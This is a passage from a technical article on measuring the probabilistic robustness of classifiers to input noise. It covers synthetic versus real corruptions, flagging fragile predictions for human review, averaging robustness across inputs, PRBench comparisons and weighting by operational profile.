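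A more accurate network usually does better on every test set, so its higher accuracy on altered images may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts a standard network's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the original one. A network's "effective robustness" is its actual accuracy on the new set minus this prediction. If standard networks with 80% accuracy on the original set normally reach 68% on the new one, one that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

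Robustness to simulated corruptions such as noise, blur and fog had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A network's resistance to synthetic changes was therefore a poor predictor of how it would handle new photographs. No single synthetic test consistently predicted the results across all the natural test sets.

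ImageNetV2, however, does not contain repeated photographs of the same scene. Two sets of video frames are closer to natural input noise. Taori and colleagues took a frame from each video and looked for the worst prediction among neighbouring frames that people see as nearly identical. Adversarially trained networks did better than expected, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But they were less accurate to begin with, and on the worst frames the adversarially trained ResNet50 networks were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ones. The test counts only the worst neighbouring frame, so it does not measure how often a label changes.

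A more recent study is more favourable to simulation. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how networks that label every pixel of a street scene performed on 15 simulated corruptions and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, average performance on the simulated images correlated at 0.759 with performance on the real ones. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks.

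The correlations for particular conditions varied widely:

| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to people. A simulator's name and appearance are therefore poor evidence that it affects a classifier the way the real condition does.

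The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues had recommended adjusting for performance on clean images, but Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. Some of the 0.759 correlation may therefore arise because better networks do better on both kinds of image. The studies also covered different tasks and natural changes.

Both studies measure the performance of whole networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the flip probability of a single prediction. Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee an accurate estimate of that probability. If real fog caused exactly twice as many errors as simulated fog in every network, the correlation would be 1 and the simulation would rank the networks correctly, but an analyst who used simulated fog as the noise model would report half the true error rate.

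## From single predictions to a claim about the classifier

Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurance company check the robustness of every prediction and give the less robust ones to a human assessor. They do not say how low the robustness must be for a prediction to go to the assessor, or how the company should allow for sampling error.

### Sorting predictions for review

With a limit of 0.95, a cautious rule is to automate a decision only if the lower end of the interval for its robustness is at least 0.95. Suppose the true robustness of the prediction for an applicant is 0.948 and the company takes 1,000 draws. The prediction would pass about 42% of the time if the company compared the estimate itself with 0.95, but about 1% of the time if it used the lower end of an exact 95% interval.

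This rule sends some predictions to the assessor unnecessarily. The table shows how often this happens for two applicants whose true robustness meets the limit.

| Draws per applicant | Most flips that still pass | Sent to review, robustness 0.98 | Sent to review, robustness 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 87% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 36 | Under 0.1% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 457 | Almost never | 0.2% |

Taking too few draws wastes the assessor's time, but a prediction below the limit still passes at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the number of draws.

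The company should save the perturbed copies whose prediction flipped, because the assessor can use them to decide what to check. If most of them have a lower income than the applicant's record, the assessor should verify the income first. Verification also removes a source of noise. For example, suppose the linear classifier from the first section is given a test point at (0.8, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each feature. The robustness is 0.921, so the prediction goes to review. If the assessor confirms that the first feature is exactly right, only the second is still noisy. The robustness then rises to 0.977, and the decision can stand without checking the second feature.

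### Are robust predictions more often correct?

Sorting a review queue by robustness helps reviewers find fragile predictions, but these are not necessarily wrong. How much fragile and wrong predictions overlap depends on why the classifier makes mistakes.

Suppose a classifier would label every input correctly if the measurements were exact. A prediction is then correct if and only if the classifier gives the true value the same label as the recorded one. If the perturbed copies represent the true value, robustness is the probability that the prediction is correct. In the earlier screening example with mostly healthy people, a positive result would be correct with probability 0.910. But if most errors arise because the classifier learned the wrong boundary or lacks an important feature, a prediction can be very robust and still wrong.

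Robustness may also add little to the class probability that many classifiers already report. In a logistic regression with the same noise at every test point, both measures rise with the size of the score, so they rank the predictions the same way. The rankings can differ only if the noise differs between test points or the classifier is not linear.

The closest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of robustness, in which the input stays fixed and the classifier's learned probabilities vary. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, study classifiers that learn a joint probability p(c, x) of a class c and feature values x, and predict the class with the highest joint probability. They replace p with a mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any other distribution, and look for the smallest ε at which some q changes the prediction.

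The most harmful q puts all its probability on the strongest rival class with the same features. If the two highest joint probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the rival catches up when (1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁. Solving for ε gives

ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂).

For example, a two-class classifier might assign a patient with common symptoms the joint probabilities 0.012 and 0.004, and a patient with rare symptoms 0.0012 and 0.0001. The class probability is 0.75 for the first patient and 0.92 for the second, but ε is 0.0079 for the first and 0.0011 for the second, so the less confident prediction is the more robust one. The score penalises unusual inputs, about which the classifier has learned little. It does not measure whether someone might have recorded the symptoms incorrectly.

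This is the global version of the score. A local version separately perturbs each part of the model, such as the probability that a patient with the disease has a fever.

Detavernier and De Bock first tested both versions on artificial data with a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. They trained it on 25, 50 or 100 examples, some of them from a distribution that differed from the test data. They then kept only the most reliable predictions according to each score and measured their accuracy. With small training sets and shifted data, the robustness scores performed better than five common measures of uncertainty. With more data and no shift, they were competitive.

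Results on real data are more mixed. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, used 14 public datasets and summarised each score by the area under its accuracy–rejection curve. This area is calculated by rejecting predictions one at a time, from least to most reliable, and averaging the accuracy of those that remain at each step, starting before any are rejected. With five predictions, one of them wrong, the area is 0.96 if the wrong one is rejected first and 0.54 if it is rejected last.

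Local robustness had the largest area on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests, a relative of random forests. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the training features corrupted, it had the largest area on 9 datasets with naive Bayes. Under standard conditions, no uncertainty measure had the largest area on more than three datasets with naive Bayes or more than four with generative forests. However, there were six uncertainty measures, so they could split the wins among them. In a direct comparison under standard conditions with naive Bayes, one of them, the average entropy of ten retrained classifiers, beat local robustness on 8 of the 14 datasets.

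The size of the difference also varied greatly. On a dataset of students' mathematics results, generative forests had an area of 0.962 with local robustness and 0.777 with the ordinary class probability. On a dataset of heart scans, naive Bayes had an area of 0.574 with global robustness and 0.946 with the class probability. Many of the predictions that seemed most robust on the heart scans must have been wrong.

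Combining the two kinds of score may be safer than choosing one. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, ranked the predictions by each score and took a weighted average of the two ranks. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, the combined ranking was best or a close second on most datasets.

An insurer could combine flip probabilities with class probabilities in the same way, but these experiments do not show that this would work, because they perturbed the model instead of the input and used only discrete features. The insurer can test the idea on old applications whose correct outcome it knows. If rejecting the least robust predictions does not raise the accuracy of the rest, robustness is a poor guide to correctness for that classifier.

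### What an average hides

To describe the classifier as a whole, an analyst can average the robustness over many test points. Zhao calls the expected value of this average total statistical robustness:

T = E[ R(X) ],

where X is a random input from the distribution of inputs the classifier receives. T is the probability that a random input keeps its label under a random perturbation. The estimate is the mean of the individual estimates for a sample of test points.

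Very different classifiers can have the same average robustness. Suppose classifier A has a robustness of 0.98 at each of 100 test points, while classifier B has a robustness of 1 at 95 points and 0.60 at the other five. Both average 0.98.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% quantile (fifth-lowest value) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 10% quantile (tenth-lowest value) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
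| Average of the lowest 10% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Share of points at or above 0.95 | 100% | 95% |
| Share of points at or above 0.99 | 0% | 95% |

B's fragile points make up only 5% of the total, so they show up in the 5% quantile but not in the 10% quantile. The average of the lowest 10% includes them. Either classifier can have the larger share of points above a threshold, depending on the threshold, so a histogram or several quantiles are more informative than any one of these numbers.

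B may still be the better choice for the insurance company. With B, the company can send five cases to the assessor and automate the other 95, whose decisions noise would never change. Sorting A's predictions by robustness would not help, because they are all equally likely to flip.

### Few test points or few draws

The average has two sources of error. The test points are a sample of all possible inputs, and the draws are a sample of all possible perturbations. Let V be the variance of the true robustness across inputs, v the average sampling variance of the individual estimates, and M the number of test points. If the test points and draws are independent, the standard error of the average is

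SE = √( (V + v)/M ).

More draws reduce only v, while more test points reduce the whole expression. If V is 0.0225 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.09, as in the earlier example of repeated runs, then v is 0.09/N.

| Test points | Draws per point | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.0150 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0068 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.0067 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.0025 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.0015 |

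Going from 100 to 10,000 draws per point barely reduces the error, because most of the error comes from variation between test points. The second, fourth and fifth rows all use 50,000 draws in total, and the error is smallest with one draw at each of 50,000 points. Extra test points are often easy to get, since the unchanged-label definition does not require their true classes, so the insurance company can use all its past applications.

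Estimating a quantile of robustness across test points takes many draws at each point. If every point has a true robustness of 0.98 and the analyst takes 100 draws, about 5% of the points will have five or more flips by chance. The estimated 5% quantile will then be about 0.95, although no point is that fragile. Adding test points does not correct this error. With 10,000 draws per point, the estimate would be about 0.978.

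### Comparing classifiers with PRBench

Averages can also be used to compare training methods. The 229 image classifiers in PRBench cover seven datasets and ten network architectures. Zhang and colleagues tested them with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, limited how much each pixel could change, and took 100 draws for each test image.

Adversarial training increases probabilistic robustness, as mentioned earlier, but reduces accuracy on clean images. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters the training images to cause errors, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. The table gives results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. Each noise level is the largest change to a pixel, as a fraction of the brightness range. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that uses a different criterion to find harmful changes.

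| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Robustness, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| With random uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 99.63 | 94.72 |

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods designed specifically for random noise. Whether this is true for a particular user depends on how large the noise is.

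The robustness columns include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. PRBench scores against the true label, which for these images is the same as the unchanged label. Multiplying robustness by clean accuracy therefore gives the share of all images that the network gets right both with and without noise:

| Training method | Right both times, noise up to 0.03 | Right both times, noise up to 0.12 |
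|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With random uniform noise | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2 | 82.9 |

With weak noise, standard training scores nine points higher than PGD, because PGD's loss of accuracy outweighs its small gain in robustness. PGD scores 35 points higher when the noise is strong. For a user who needs correct labels from a camera with little noise, standard training or training with random noise is the better choice.

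Scoring only correctly classified images also means that each network is scored on a different set of images. The PGD network's score excludes about 16% of the test set, compared with 5% for the standard network. The excluded images are probably the harder ones, so part of PGD's advantage may come from being scored on easier images. Zhang and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a network deserves no credit for being "robustly wrong". But a company that wants to know how often its decisions would change has to include the wrong ones, since it doesn't know which they are.

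PRBench also reports the share of images with a robustness of at least 99%. With 100 draws, an image reaches this level if at most one copy causes an error. An image with a true robustness of 98.5% would still reach it about 56% of the time, so this share is less reliable than the average.

The ranking may not hold for a particular sensor, because all three kinds of noise are generic and disturb each pixel independently. Someone choosing a network for a particular camera should repeat the comparison with a model of that camera's noise.

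### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

A test set rarely contains each kind of input in the proportion that occurs in use. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao describes work that divides the input space into parts, estimates from data how often inputs fall in each, and uses these frequencies to weight the robustness. If part j has a frequency wⱼ and an average robustness Rⱼ, the weighted average is

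T = Σ wⱼRⱼ.

Suppose the insurance company receives applications online and on paper. Clerks make mistakes when they type in the paper forms, so the average flip probability is 0.04 for paper applications and 0.002 for online ones. If half of the test points come from each group, the unweighted average is 0.021. If only 10% of real applications arrive on paper, the correct average is 0.0058. If the company then takes over a competitor and the paper share rises to 80%, the correct average becomes 0.032, although neither the classifier nor the noise in either group has changed.

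Weighting does not make up for having too few test points from a group. A group may account for 30% of applications but only 20 of the 1,000 test points. Its average is then based on only 20 points, and any error in that average affects the overall estimate 15 times as much as it would without weighting. The company should collect more test points from that group.

With a suitable profile, the company could claim that ordinary recording errors would change no more than 1% of its decisions next year. If it sends fragile cases to an assessor, it should calculate a separate figure for the automated decisions. Both figures measure how many decisions the errors would change, not how many decisions are wrong.

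### From the classifier to the system

Safety depends on the whole system, including backup components, fail-safe mechanisms and human oversight. Zhao argues that probabilistic robustness can contribute evidence about safety, but that there is not yet a rigorous way to turn the classifier's figures into a claim about the system. He lists three unresolved questions.

A claim about the classifier requires choosing a measure of reliability that suits the application and deciding what level of risk is acceptable. A system that acts only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown, needs a probability of failure per demand. One that operates continuously, such as flight control software, needs a failure rate per hour. Safety standards set limits on these two measures, which are both different from a flip probability per input.

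Another question is how to translate the system's requirements into settings for the classifier's test. The definition of a failure has to match a failure of the system, and the calculation has to account for how components fail together. Suppose a camera on a vehicle takes 30 images per second, and noise flips the label of each with probability 0.001, which gives an average of 108 flips per hour. The system could instead take a majority vote over each successive group of three images. If the noise is independent from one image to the next, the vote is wrong about 0.1 times per hour. If dirt on the lens causes the flips and affects all three images equally, the vote is wrong 36 times per hour. The flip probability for a single image is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to calculate how often the system fails.

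The remaining question is how to account for the uncertainty of the estimates in the final claim. Most methods for estimating robustness also estimate their own sampling error, but the frequencies in the operational profile and the assumptions about shared failures are uncertain too. Zhao also calls for case studies that cover every step from a classifier's robustness to a system's safety, which would require experts in machine learning, reliability and the application to work together.
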